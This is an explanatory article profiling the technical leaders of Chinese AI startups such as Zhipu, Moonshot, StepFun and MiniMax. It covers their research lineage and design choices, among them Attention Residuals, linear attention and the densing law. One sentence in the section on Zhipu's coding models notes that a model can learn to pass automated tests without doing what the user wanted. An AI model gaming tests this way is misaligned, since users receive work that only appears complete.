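# Technical co-founders and CTOs of China's leading AI startups

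## Who holds the technical posts, and the research they came from

China's leading AI startups, nearly all less than five years old, train large AI models or build products on them. The Chinese press calls six of them the "six tigers": Zhipu AI, MiniMax, Moonshot AI, Baichuan, 01.AI and StepFun. The others include DeepSeek, whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025; ModelBest, which makes small models for phones and other devices; Shengshu, which makes the video generator Vidu; Manus, known for a product that carries out online tasks; and Light Year Beyond, which lasted only a few months in 2023. Most of the people who direct research at these firms were already well known as scientists or engineers before they started a company. In Chinese names below, the family name comes first.

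A large language model is a neural network, a program that passes data through many layers of simple arithmetic. The adjustable numbers in those layers are its parameters. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, the model learns to predict text or other data one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Reinforcement learning usually comes later, when the model tries tasks and is rewarded for good results. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a 2017 design that relies on attention, a mechanism for weighing which earlier information to use. An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. A model has open weights when its maker publishes the parameters for anyone to download and run. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a term the leaders define differently. Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a model's decisions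 from its internal computations.

### What the titles mean

A technical co-founder is a founder whose main work is research or engineering, whatever the formal title. A chief scientist sets the long-term direction of research, sometimes while also holding a university professorship. The chief technology officer (CTO) at these companies often runs computing systems and engineering, which means keeping thousands of chips busy on one training run and serving the finished model to users. At several of the firms, the chief executive decides what to train, so the CTO may have less say over the models than the title suggests.

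Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's founder and chief executive, has no technical title, but he has the best-known research record in the company and decided in 2025 to drop one model line for another. Yan Junjie is MiniMax's chairman, chief executive and CTO. Under him, Zhao Pengyu leads research on language models and Zhou Yucong leads research on visual models. DeepSeek has no publicly known CTO. Its founder and chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, was the corresponding author when *Nature* published the R1 paper in 2025, a role normally held by the person responsible for the research.

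Zhipu is the oddest case because it shows that a chief scientist without a board seat can hold more power than the chief executive. Caixin Global (2026) describes a three-way split, with Tang Jie as chief scientist in charge of technology, Zhang Peng as chief executive in charge of selling it, and Liu Debing as chairman in charge of capital. A June 2026 announcement by Knowledge Atlas Technology (2026), the name under which Zhipu trades in Hong Kong, lists nine directors, including Zhang and Liu but not Tang. Yet Digitimes, drawing on filings from before the listing, names Tang and Liu as the company's effective controllers. Tang directly owned about 7.4% of the shares, while Liu owned very little but controlled some 17.4% of the votes through a shareholding platform. The press sometimes overstates Tang's formal title. *智谱CEO唐杰发内部信* (2026), published by the financial portal Eastmoney (东方财富网),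 reproduces a letter from Tang and calls him CEO in the headline but founder in the text.

Sources that give Moonshot's Zhang Yutao a title call him CTO, but accounts of his job differ. The Wire China names him only as one of four founders. According to Tech Buzz China's *ZHANG Yutao (张宇韬)* (2026), he oversees technical architecture and model development, but Caixin Global's profile of Yang attributes model training to another co-founder, Zhou Xinyu. According to *谁在训练 Kimi K3 ?*, from the technology site Leiphone (雷峰网), Zhou runs the algorithm team and a vice-president, Xu Xinran, runs the computing infrastructure, which a CTO might run elsewhere. Leiphone also counts five founders, not four. Zhang Yutao is not the same person as Zhang Yutong, Moonshot's president, whom KrASIA's *Moonshot AI targets August 27 closing for pre-IPO round* quotes on revenue.

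Sources disagree on who has set StepFun's technical direction since Yin Qi became chairman in January 2026. Gasgoo's *Personnel Changes* names Yin. *阶跃星辰* (2026), a later history of the company by the Chinese business-writing studio 镜相工作室, describes the founder, Jiang Daxin, as still in charge of research and daily operations, with Yin handling strategy, capital and devices. The later account is more detailed and probably the better guide to how the firm works. Two other sources, neither of them strong evidence, disagree on whether the chief scientist, Zhang Xiangyu, counts as a founder. The directory labindex lists him as one, while Wikipedia's *StepFun* names only Jiang, Zhu Yibo and Jiao Binxing.

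The table lists each leader's post as of December 2026, as far as public information shows. The date in brackets is when the post was last confirmed, and for the smaller firms it is often a year old.

| Company | Founded | Technical leader | Earlier employer or laboratory | Post in December 2026 (latest confirmation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu AI | 2019 | Tang Jie | Tsinghua Knowledge Engineering Group | Chief scientist (July 2026) |
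| Zhipu AI | 2019 | Zhang Peng | Tsinghua Knowledge Engineering Group | Chief executive (July 2026) |
| MiniMax | 2021–22 | Yan Junjie | SenseTime | Chairman, chief executive and CTO (2025) |
| Moonshot AI | 2023 | Yang Zhilin | Carnegie Mellon; Recurrent AI | Chief executive (July 2026) |
| Moonshot AI | 2023 | Zhang Yutao | Tsinghua Knowledge Engineering Group; Recurrent AI | CTO; accounts of the role differ (July 2026) |
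| Moonshot AI | 2023 | Zhou Xinyu | Megvii | Head of algorithms (July 2026) |
| Moonshot AI | 2023 | Wu Yuxin | Meta's AI research laboratory | Co-founder (July 2026) |
| StepFun | 2023 | Jiang Daxin | Microsoft | Chief executive (November 2026) |
| StepFun | 2023 | Zhang Xiangyu | Microsoft Research Asia; Megvii | Chief scientist; founder status disputed (December 2026) |
| StepFun | 2023 | Zhu Yibo | Microsoft Research; ByteDance | CTO (January 2026) |
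| StepFun | 2023 | Jiao Binxing | Microsoft Bing | Head of data (at founding) |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | Liang Wenfeng | High-Flyer, a quantitative fund | Chief executive (2025) |
| Baichuan | 2023 | Wang Xiaochuan | Sogou | Chief executive (2025) |
| 01.AI | 2023 | Kai-Fu Lee | Microsoft Research Asia; Google China | Chief executive (2025) |
| ModelBest | 2022 | Liu Zhiyuan | Tsinghua language-processing group | Chief scientist (2025) |
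| ModelBest | 2022 | Zeng Guoyang | Tsinghua language-processing group | CTO (2025) |
| Shengshu | 2023 | Zhu Jun | Tsinghua machine-learning group | Chief scientist (2025) |
| Shengshu | 2023 | Tang Jiayu | Tsinghua; RealAI | Founding chief executive (2024) |
| Shengshu | 2023 | Bao Fan | Tsinghua machine-learning group | CTO (2025) |
| Manus | 2022 | Ji Yichao | Peak Labs, his own startup | Chief scientist (2025) |
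| Light Year Beyond | 2023 | Yuan Jinhui | Microsoft Research Asia; OneFlow | None; Meituan bought the firm in 2023 |

### Tsinghua's laboratories

Zhipu and Moonshot both trace back to the Knowledge Engineering Group, a laboratory at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Tang Jie took a doctorate there in 2006 and then built AMiner, a search engine for academic papers and their authors that has served more than 30 million users, according to Caixin Global. In a July 2026 letter to staff, published by the business outlet 36Kr (*智谱创始人唐杰发内部信*, 2026), Tang recalled running AMiner from a single desktop computer in 2006. Zhang Peng joined the group in 2005, after a master's degree, and finished a doctorate in 2018, according to Tech Buzz China (2026). Liu Debing came to Tsinghua as a senior engineer in 2013. The three set up Zhipu in June 2019 with several colleagues, whom some sources also count as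 founders.

Yang Zhilin entered Tsinghua in 2011 to study thermal engineering, then switched to computer science and joined Tang's laboratory. When Yang competed for the university's top student award in 2014, Tang presented him as the most talented student he had seen in years, according to the state-run China News Service (中国新闻网, *让马斯克拿不准，让黄仁勋和美国政府唱反调，月之暗面的杨植麟到底是谁？*, 2026). Zhang Yutao wrote his doctorate under Tang and led the engineering of AMiner. Tang and his two former students now sell competing models, and Zhipu's shares fell by more than 42% in two trading days after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026.

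Of Moonshot's founders, Yang took the most international path after Tsinghua. He completed a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in four years under Ruslan Salakhutdinov, who then directed AI research at Apple, and William Cohen of Google, and he interned at Google and Meta. Apple tried to hire him. Salakhutdinov told The Wire China that Yang turned down such offers because he would always regret not starting a company. He and Zhang Yutao had already started one in 2016, Recurrent AI, which sold AI tools to businesses and raised nearly $100 million. In 2021 it helped Huawei build Pangu, which its makers billed as the first Chinese-language model with 100 billion parameters. Yang therefore had some experience of training at scale well before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, unlike most founders of his generation.

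ModelBest and Shengshu came out of other Tsinghua groups. ModelBest's Liu Zhiyuan teaches in the university's natural-language-processing laboratory, and Zeng Guoyang joined it as an undergraduate and worked on its early Chinese language models. Shengshu's Zhu Jun leads a group specialising in probabilistic machine learning, the mathematics behind image and video generators. Tang Jiayu, who studied computer science at Tsinghua, worked at RealAI, an earlier company from the same circle, before becoming Shengshu's first chief executive. Liu and Zhu kept their university posts, as Tang Jie did. This lets a company get to know the group's students before other employers do, and means its chief scientist works there part-time.

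### Microsoft, Megvii and the other employers

Jiang Daxin spent sixteen years at Microsoft. He earned a doctorate at the State University of New York at Buffalo and was an assistant professor in Singapore before joining Microsoft Research Asia, the company's Beijing laboratory, in 2007 (Tech Buzz China, *JIANG Daxin (姜大昕)*, 2026). He became corporate vice-president and chief scientist of Microsoft's Asian engineering centre, and worked on the Bing search engine and the assistant Cortana.

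According to 镜相工作室's history, Jiang gave Microsoft a ten-page technical document in early 2023 arguing that it should train its own large model. Microsoft did not take up the proposal and kept backing OpenAI, in which it was then making a multibillion-dollar investment. Jiang left and started StepFun that April. Chinese media have often retold the story, but the document is not public, and the reported refusal resembles a typical founder's legend. The timing is plausible, because a company investing billions in OpenAI had an obvious reason not to pay for a second effort in Asia.

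Jiao Binxing, who had led the core search team at Bing, joined StepFun to lead its data work. Zhang Xiangyu and much of the algorithm team came from Megvii, a Beijing company known for face recognition. One engineer who joined in December 2023 told 镜相工作室 he remembered that the company had chips and that Zhang was there.

Zhu Yibo also spent time at Microsoft, but he belongs to neither the Bing nor the Megvii group. In 2015, as a doctoral student at the University of California, Santa Barbara, he was first author, with Microsoft colleagues, of *Congestion Control for Large-Scale RDMA Deployments*, on how to keep traffic flowing when servers in a data centre read each other's memory directly. By 2020 he was at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and a co-author of a paper on BytePS, a system that speeds up the training of one neural network across many machines. Both problems recur at larger scale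 in clusters that train language models, where much of the money spent on chips is wasted if they sit idle waiting for each other's results. He has since built several clusters, each with more than 10,000 chips.

Two of Moonshot's technical leaders also came from Megvii. Zhou Xinyu, who heads algorithms at Moonshot, interned at Megvii in his last year at Tsinghua and stayed on. Tech Buzz China's *ZHOU Xinyu (周昕宇)* (2026) records that he and Zhang Xiangyu, the chief scientist of StepFun, were joint first authors of ShuffleNet. The paper, one of the best known for both men, describes a vision network light enough to run on a phone. Xu Xinran, who now runs Moonshot's infrastructure, worked on Megvii's training software. Wu Yuxin came to Moonshot from Meta, where he helped create Detectron2, a widely used toolkit for finding objects in images.

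Several people at MiniMax came from SenseTime, Megvii's larger rival in computer vision. After a doctorate at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and postdoctoral work at Tsinghua, Yan Junjie spent more than six years at SenseTime, where he became a vice-president and deputy head of its research institute. Zhou Yucong and the chief operating officer, Yun Yeyi, also worked there. The language-model lead, Zhao Pengyu, who had not worked at SenseTime, built recommendation algorithms for a streaming company until 2023.

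DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a fund that trades shares using computer models, rather than out of a scientific institution. Liang Wenfeng, who studied engineering at Zhejiang University, co-founded the fund. By 2021 High-Flyer had assembled about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips for its own research. DeepSeek therefore began in 2023 with a large cluster and engineers who knew how to use it, while rivals were still raising money for theirs.

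The remaining leaders came mainly from the internet industry. Wang Xiaochuan of Baichuan created the Sogou search engine (Bamboo Works, *Moonshot aims for meteoric valuation with a $3 billion Hong Kong IPO*). Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI wrote a doctorate on speech recognition at Carnegie Mellon in the 1980s, founded Microsoft's Beijing laboratory and later ran Google in China. Ji Yichao of Manus had written a popular phone browser as a teenager and then built a search engine at his own startup. His post differs from the others because Manus became known for an agent that ran on other companies' models. Wang Huiwen, a co-founder of the delivery company Meituan, provided the money and the idea for Light Year Beyond. Yuan Jinhui, formerly of Microsoft Research Asia, provided the technical expertise. His company OneFlow made software for training neural networks.

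### ResNet and the residual connection

Zhang Xiangyu is best known for *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), which he worked on as a doctoral student at Microsoft Research Asia, before Megvii. He was second author, alongside Kaiming He, Shaoqing Ren and Jian Sun. The paper started from the puzzling finding that, past a certain depth, adding layers made networks perform worse, even on the images they had trained on. In principle, a deeper network can always match a shallower one if its extra layers copy their input unchanged, but training was failing to find that solution.

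The remedy was to make copying the default. A block of layers that receives an input x normally has to produce the whole output itself. In a residual network the block's output is

y = x + F(x)

where F(x) is what its layers compute, and the link that carries x around them is the residual connection. If the best thing a block can do is nothing, training only has to push F towards zero. That is much easier than teaching several layers to reproduce x exactly.

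The link also helps preserve the training signal. Training works backwards from the error at the output, multiplying the signal by each layer's slope. If each of 100 plain layers had a slope of 0.9, about 0.00003 of the signal would reach the bottom. A residual block has a slope of 1 + F′(x), and the 1 gives the signal a path through the block that doesn't shrink it. The four researchers set out this argument in a second paper in 2016. In the first, they had doubted that vanishing signals were the problem, because their plain networks already used a technique that prevents them. The full reason residual connections work so well was therefore less clear then than textbooks suggest.

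On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, increasing a plain network from 18 to 34 layers raised the error from 27.9% to 28.5%. With residual connections, the same change lowered it from 27.9% to 25.0%. An ensemble of such networks, up to 152 layers deep, won the 2015 ImageNet contest. Depth still had limits. On a smaller set of images, a network of 1,202 layers trained without difficulty but did worse on new images than one of 110. Transformers place a residual connection around every attention layer, so practically every language model now uses them. Zhang has continued to work on depth at StepFun. In a recent talk at Tsinghua, he reviewed a "narrow and deep" design, as the journalist Zheng Xinwei reported in December in *反思“窄而深”* (郑, 2026).

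### Transformer-XL and XLNet

Yang Zhilin's two best-known papers, both from 2019, deal with how a language model uses context. Early transformers read text in separate segments of fixed length and had no access to earlier segments when they started a new one. *Transformer-XL*, on which Yang and Zihang Dai were equal first authors, stores the internal results from the previous segment and lets attention look back at them. Each layer draws on the layer below in the earlier segment, so a model with more layers can use text from further back. The third word of the stored segment and the third word of the new one would normally be marked with the same position, so the model encodes the distance between words instead of their absolute positions. *Transformer-XL* reports that the model learned dependencies about 450% longer than a standard transformer could.

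*XLNet* took on BERT, Google's leading language model of the day. BERT learned by guessing words that its trainers had hidden, using the text on both sides. Its weakness was that it guessed each hidden word independently. Hide the first two words of "New York is a city", and BERT predicts "New" from "is a city" and "York" from "is a city", without learning that "York" tends to follow "New". XLNet predicts the words one after another but in a random order, a different one each time. Formally, training maximises the average, over possible orders z, of

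log p(x_z1) + log p(x_z2 | x_z1) + log p(x_z3 | x_z1, x_z2) + …

The sentence stays in its normal order, and only the words available for each prediction change. Over many prediction orders, the model is trained to predict each word from the words on both sides of it, and the link between "New" and "York" is no longer lost.

XLNet beat BERT on 20 tasks. A month later, Facebook's RoBERTa showed that BERT could match or exceed XLNet's results if it trained for longer on more data, which suggests that part of XLNet's lead had come from scale. The field then settled on plain left-to-right prediction rather than XLNet's random ordering. The problem Transformer-XL addressed, handling long texts, remained relevant for much longer, and Moonshot built its first product around reading very long texts.

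### GLM-130B

Tang Jie's reputation as a builder of large models dates from 2022. After OpenAI's GPT-3 appeared in 2020, Zhipu joined Wudao 2.0, a Beijing research project whose model had 1.75 trillion parameters, then went back to smaller models because of the cost. Caixin Global reports that Zhipu decided in late 2021 to build another model with more than 100 billion parameters, and bought second-hand graphics chips from game developers to save money. That model, the Chinese-English GLM-130B, came out in August 2022 with 130 billion parameters.

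GLM trains by filling in missing stretches of text, writing each one from left to right while attending to the text on both sides. Keeping such a large run stable was harder, because the error kept spiking and ruining the training. The team traced the spikes to the layer that turns words into numbers and cut that layer's training signal to a tenth. The published paper describes a run of about two months on 768 Nvidia A100 data-centre chips, so it is unclear what the second-hand cards were for. Compressing the finished model to four bits per parameter let it run on four consumer graphics cards, and Zhipu gave the weights to researchers.

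The model was released about three months before ChatGPT. In his 2026 letter, Tang placed this achievement a year and a half before ChatGPT took off, but only the earliest planning could fit that interval. The release was still early, since very few groups outside the large American companies had trained and shared a model of that size. Tang was the senior author, and students and colleagues did much of the work, with Zeng Aohan as one of the lead authors.

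### The diffusion transformer behind Vidu

Zhu Jun's group made its mark in image generation. A diffusion model learns by adding random noise to a picture and training a network to predict the noise:

noisy picture = a × picture + b × noise

Here a shrinks and b grows as the noise increases. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step. Until 2022, the prediction network was nearly always a U-Net, which shrinks the image through a series of filters and then enlarges it again.

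In September 2022 Bao Fan, then Zhu's doctoral student, and colleagues replaced the U-Net with a transformer in *All are Worth Words*. Their design, U-ViT, cuts the noisy image into patches and treats the patches, the noise level and the text prompt as tokens. It keeps the U-Net's long links, which carry fine detail from early layers directly to late ones. These links resemble residual connections, but they span much of the network and combine the two signals with learned weights instead of adding them. Image quality fell sharply when the team removed the links, but the U-Net's shrinking and enlarging steps were not needed. The better-known Diffusion Transformer, which OpenAI cited as a basis for its video generator Sora, appeared three months after U-ViT.

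Vidu, which Shengshu and Tsinghua presented in April 2024, adapts U-ViT to video. It first compresses a clip in both space and time, then cuts the result into small blocks that each cover a patch of the picture over a short interval. U-ViT removes the noise from all the blocks together, so attention can compare an object in the first second with the same object in the last. This let the first version produce 16 seconds of high-definition video without stitching shorter clips together. Bao, by then Shengshu's CTO, was also first author of the Vidu report.

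## Five technical decisions and how they were made

Most of the models in this section are mixtures of experts. Such a model divides most of its parameters among many small sub-networks, the experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Its total number of parameters largely determines how much memory it needs, while the much smaller number active for each token determines how much computing that token takes. The cost of using a model also depends on how many tokens it produces, so one that reasons at length before answering can cost more than a bigger one that answers briefly.

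### StepFun's narrow, deep network

Zhang Xiangyu wanted to solve the problem of long reasoning with Step 5, which StepFun released on December 1, 2026. The model has about 600 billion parameters, about 27 billion of them active. In the Tsinghua talk that 郑 reported, Zhang said a main reason for choosing a narrow, deep network was to get the same quality of reasoning from fewer tokens. A network's width is how many numbers represent each token inside it, and its depth is how many layers it has. The layers run one after another, so each adds a step of computation before the model writes the next token. In theory, a deeper network can do in its layers some of the reasoning that a shallower one has to write out.

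Step 5 kept the architecture of its preview version, so if both were equally narrow and deep, depth cannot explain the differences in their results. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, found that Step 5 used 53% fewer output tokens per task than the preview, as a weighted average. Over the whole set of tests, token use fell by about 38%, according to the technology site IT之家's *阶跃星辰发布新一代旗舰模型 Step 5* (2026), and the cost per task fell by 36%. Step 5's score on Artificial Analysis's intelligence index rose from 29 to 40.

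Zhang was just as cautious. He attributed much of the improvement to better post-training data, which is used after pretraining to teach a model to carry out tasks. He said there was no clear causal evidence that depth saves tokens, and that adding layers had not really solved multi-step reasoning. For the next model, he might consider loops with intermediate supervision. A looped network passes its data through the same layers several times, and intermediate supervision gives it a training signal during those passes as well as at the end. Training would add passes gradually so that the model learned to use each one.

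Zhang had been thinking about hidden reasoning steps for some time. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Zhang Xiaojun, he described a puzzle from StepFun's earlier training runs. As the models grew, their knowledge and conversation kept improving, but their mathematics improved, levelled off and then got worse. He thought this happened because text on the web often leaves out steps, and large models predict well enough to skip them too, while smaller models have to work line by line. If a model writes out all ten steps of a problem and gets each one right 99.9% of the time, it will solve the problem 99% of the time. If it takes the steps two at a time and gets each jump right 95% of the time, it will succeed only 77% of the time.

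Pretraining rewards a model for matching its text, even where the text skips steps. Reinforcement learning can reward the right answer instead, and Zhang thought it also taught models to go back at key points and try another route. He and Jiang Daxin were among the authors of *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025), which tested how simple such training could be. The team started from a pretrained model with no reasoning training and rewarded it only when a fixed rule judged its final answer correct. They used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method in which a second network, the critic, estimates the chance of success at each point in the answer. With the settings they chose, the credit for a token is

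credit = final reward − critic's estimate at that token

If the critic estimates the chance of success at 0.4, the token scores 0.6 when the answer is right and -0.4 when it is wrong. The team also dropped the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, and the answers still grew longer and more accurate.

The 32-billion-parameter version beat a model that DeepSeek had trained from the same base, and it took a tenth as many training steps. On the 30-question AIME 2024 mathematics contest, though, it led by only about one percentage point. The experiment is stronger evidence that a plain method works than that it works better than DeepSeek's. It also does not test Zhang's explanation of the decline in large models, which would require comparing models that differ only in size.

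The plan for Step 5 is slightly at odds with that explanation. Zhang had blamed mistakes on the hidden steps that large models took, but then wanted a network to take more of them. The two views are consistent if hidden steps are reliable only when they are checked during training, which may be why intermediate supervision now appeals to him.

### Moonshot's Attention Residuals

Moonshot changed how the layers of its models pass information to one another. The idea came from Su Jianlin, a researcher who works remotely from Guangzhou with the team in Beijing. According to an account by Wei Bing of the business outlet LatePost, translated in *The Thirty-Something Coup* (Zhou, 2026), Su read a DeepSeek paper around the Spring Festival of 2026 on a method called mHC, which gives a network several parallel residual streams and learns how to mix them. Since the method was already taking weighted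 sums, Su wondered why it did not use attention. Two colleagues, Zhang Yu and the 17-year-old Chen Guangyu, joined him to test the idea on larger models.

In an ordinary residual network, every layer receives the plain sum of everything before it. If v₀ is the token's starting representation, or embedding, and v₁, v₂ and so on are the outputs of successive layers, the input to layer l is

h_l = v₀ + v₁ + … + v_(l−1)

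As the sum grows with depth, each layer's share of it shrinks, and later layers have to produce ever larger outputs to have any influence. *Attention Residuals* (2026), by Moonshot's Kimi team, replaces the plain sum with a weighted one:

h_l = α₀v₀ + α₁v₁ + … + α_(l−1)v_(l−1)

Layer l computes the weights α using its query w_l, a learned list of numbers. The model rescales each earlier output to a common size, multiplies it by the query entry by entry, and adds up the results to get a score. A softmax then converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, with each weight proportional to e raised to its score.

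For example, a three-layer network might represent each token with two numbers. The embedding is (1, 1), layer 1 outputs (1, −1) and layer 2 outputs (−3, 3). An ordinary network gives layer 3 the sum, (−1, 3), which is dominated by layer 2's large output. If layer 3 instead has the query (1, 1), the three sources are rescaled for scoring to (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and their scores are 2, 0 and 0. The embedding gets a weight of 0.787 and the other two get about 0.107 each, so layer 3 receives roughly (0.57, 1.00), which is much closer to the embedding. Queries start at zero, which gives every source the same weight, and the weights diverge during training.

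The full method needs more memory because it uses every earlier layer's output, while an ordinary network carries only one running sum. Small training runs keep those outputs anyway, but large runs normally discard them and recompute them later. Large runs also spread the layers over many machines, so each output would have to be sent between machines. The training team calculated that Moonshot, which Su later described as "still poor" at the time, could not afford the extra memory and communication for a model with trillions of parameters.

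Moonshot therefore grouped the layers into blocks, usually about eight. The model adds up the outputs within each block as usual and applies attention only to the block totals, the embedding and the running total of the current block. The team's largest test model had 54 layers, counting attention and expert layers separately, and had to store ten sources instead of up to 55. With eight blocks, storage for a 128,000-token text still took 15 gigabytes. Splitting it across chips reduced this to about 1.9 gigabytes per chip, and processing the text in chunks reduced it further, to less than 0.3.

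In March 2026, four months before Kimi K3's expected release, the researchers asked Yang Zhilin to put the method into the model. A late change could have delayed a training run on several thousand chips. According to Wei, Yang decided to wait for the change. K3 came out on July 16, so any delay was probably short.

Yang had fairly good evidence for the method. In the team's smaller experiments, the block version matched an ordinary network that used 1.25 times as much computing. The team also trained a 48-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens with and without the method. The version with it scored at least as well on all 15 benchmarks, but the gains were uneven. The score on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, rose from 36.9 to 44.4, while the score on MMLU-Pro, a broader test of knowledge and reasoning, stayed at 52.2. Training took less than 4% longer and answering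 less than 2% longer. The block method predicted text about as well as a version of DeepSeek's mHC, doing slightly worse at the three smallest of five model sizes and slightly better at the two largest, but it moved only about a sixth as much data in and out of memory at each layer.

The experiments also gave some support to Zhang Xiangyu's preference for depth. With compute and active parameters held fixed, the best ordinary network was about 60 times as wide as it was deep. With Attention Residuals, the best ratio fell to about 45, so the best network was deeper and narrower. The team measured only how well these networks predicted text, not how many tokens they needed to reason, and warned that deeper models usually answer more slowly.

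K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*. In its announcement of K3, Moonshot says the model turns computing into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, K2, but credits this to all the changes in design, data and training together. Isolating the effect of Attention Residuals at that scale would mean training a second giant model without them. K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index at release, but it was expensive to run. An average test task cost $0.94, compared with about $0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to 许 (2026) in *最像DeepSeek的Kimi K3，没有复制关键一击*. Other developers have since adopted Attention Residuals, and *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes an 80-billion-parameter model that uses the block version.

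### MiniMax's return to full attention

K3 uses full attention to compare every block across its depth, but most of its layers use linear attention along the text. Full attention takes a manageable amount of compute across a few dozen layers, but far more across a million tokens. MiniMax adopted linear attention before Moonshot did, then dropped it in 2025.

In full attention, each new token is compared with every earlier one. By the 100,000th token, each layer makes about 100,000 comparisons to produce one more, and it has to keep a record of all the earlier tokens. Linear attention keeps a summary S of fixed size instead. Each token t has a key k, which works like a label, a value v, which holds its content, and a query q, which looks things up:

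S_t = S_(t−1) + k_t v_tᵀ

output_t = q_t S_t

The summary is the same size after 100,000 tokens as after ten. But many facts must share that space, and a detail the model gave little weight when processing it may be hard to recover later.

MiniMax-M1, released in June 2025, used a fast form of this called lightning attention in seven of every eight layers and full attention in the eighth. It had 456 billion parameters, with about 46 billion active. According to MiniMax's technical report, M1 needed about a quarter of the computing that DeepSeek R1 would need to write 100,000 tokens. That also reduced the computing needed for reinforcement learning, which is mostly spent generating long answers. The reinforcement learning run took three weeks on 512 Nvidia H800 chips and cost about $535,000 in rental fees.

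Four months later MiniMax released M2, a smaller model with 230 billion parameters, 10 billion of them active, which used full attention in every layer. Yan Junjie, as both chief executive and CTO, had the final say on such matters, but Sun Haohai, who led pretraining, gave the public explanation in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* (2025), which Zhao Pengyu posted on Sun's behalf. Sun recalled that MiniMax's mixed design had matched full attention on the standard tests of the time. At larger scale it was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, which means combining facts from different parts of a text. The team could devise new tests for that weakness but couldn't rule out others that would appear only in a bigger model.

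The savings were also smaller in practice than in theory, because software for full attention had been tuned for years, while linear attention still lacked good support for reusing computation on text that many requests share. Such reuse matters a great deal for agents, which resend a long history at every step. At its release, M2 scored higher than any other open-weight model on Artificial Analysis's index. But it differed from M1 in size, data and training as well as attention, so we can't infer much from its success about how a linear version would have done.

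Moonshot reached the opposite conclusion in the same week. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang Yu and colleagues, 2025) reported that a mix of three linear layers to one full layer beat full attention when both models had the same training. Yang told a Beijing conference in January 2026 that the design was also six to ten times faster, according to ChinaTalk's summary in *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). Moonshot's version learns what to erase from its running summary of the text as it reads, while lightning attention fades old information at a fixed rate. It also has twice M1's share of full layers. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, K3 kept roughly that three-to-one mix, with 69 linear layers out of 93, and so did its November successor, K3.1 Pro. K3 makes it hard to argue that linear attention fails at large scale in general. Sun's objections apply better to the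 version MiniMax had and the software available in 2025, and he expected the method to become more attractive as texts grew longer.

### Zhipu's turn to coding

In 2025 Zhipu decided, after long arguments within the company, to focus on training models to code. That January DeepSeek, another Chinese company, had released R1, a free model that reasoned about as well as OpenAI's best public one, and Tang Jie concluded that the contest to build a better chatbot was largely over. He had made a similar change in 2019, when his laboratory put aside knowledge graphs and graph neural networks, two fields in which it was doing well internationally, to work on large models.

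At the January 2026 conference, which Zhipu hosted with Tsinghua, Tang described two paths that were open in early 2025. One combined reasoning with programming and agents, and the other led towards research assistants that search for material and write long reports. Zhipu chose the first without dropping the second entirely. In July 2025 it released GLM-4.5, which combined reasoning, coding and agent work in one model with 355 billion parameters, 32 billion of them active.

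Users soon found the limits of GLM-4.5. Tang gave the example of a request to build a version of the game Plants vs. Zombies from a single prompt, which requires working graphics, rules, scoring and mouse controls. The model produced a program full of bugs. It could write code, but it had been trained too little in real programming environments, where one change can break something elsewhere.

Zhipu then collected many such environments for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model receives a project and a task, edits the files and runs the program, and automatic tests determine whether it earns a reward. No person has to grade the attempts, so Zhipu can repeat the exercise many times. Zhipu combined this with supervised training on worked examples. GLM-4.5 had solved 64.2% of the 500 real software problems in SWE-bench Verified. GLM-4.7, released that December, solved 73.8%.

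It is hard to say how much of that gain came from the new environments, because the models also changed in other ways between July and December. Automatic tests can show that a zombie loses health when a pea hits it, but not that the game is fun, and a model can learn to pass the tests without doing what the user wanted. Moonshot and Alibaba made the same choice as Zhipu, releasing models for coding and agents that July. Tang said that GLM-4.5 led on the day it came out and that the Chinese laboratories kept overtaking one another. He also thought China's gap with the United States might be widening, because the American companies kept most of their best models closed.

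### ModelBest's densing law

Phones have little memory, so ModelBest cannot simply add parameters. Its chief scientist, Liu Zhiyuan, made the ability packed into each parameter the company's main measure of progress. Xiao Chaojun, Cai Jie, Zhao Weilin and colleagues, including Liu and the CTO, Zeng Guoyang, set out the idea in *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024):

capability density = effective parameters ÷ actual parameters

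A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same scores. To estimate it, the researchers trained a family of small reference models and measured how prediction error falls with size. They then fitted a curve relating prediction error to benchmark scores, which let them work back from a score to the size of the reference model that would match it. If a 2.4-billion-parameter model performs as well as a 4.8-billion-parameter reference model, its density is 4.8 divided by 2.4, or 2.

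When the researchers plotted open-weight models by release date, the highest density rose exponentially. The later journal version, which covered 51 models released up to April 2025, put the doubling time at about 3.5 months. ModelBest's first MiniCPM model offers a rough check. It came out on February 1, 2024, about 4.2 months after Mistral 7B, a French model with 7.2 billion parameters and similar scores. The law predicts that density will grow by a factor of 2^(4.2/3.5), or about 2.3, in that time, so matching Mistral 7B should have taken about 3.1 billion parameters, compared with the 2.4 billion MiniCPM had.

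Much of that came from careful training. The MiniCPM team first tested its settings on much smaller models. It set the learning rate, which controls how much each training step adjusts the parameters, to rise briefly, stay level for most of the run and drop steeply at the end. Prediction error falls quickly during the drop, so the team saved its best data for that stage. The level rate also lets a team extend a run without deciding its length in advance. Developers adopted the schedule for much larger models too, and Moonshot used it for its 48-billion-parameter test of Attention Residuals. ModelBest took the approach further with MiniCPM4 in June 2025. The 8-billion-parameter version performed about as well as Alibaba's Qwen3-8B after training on 8 trillion tokens, compared with Qwen's 36 trillion.

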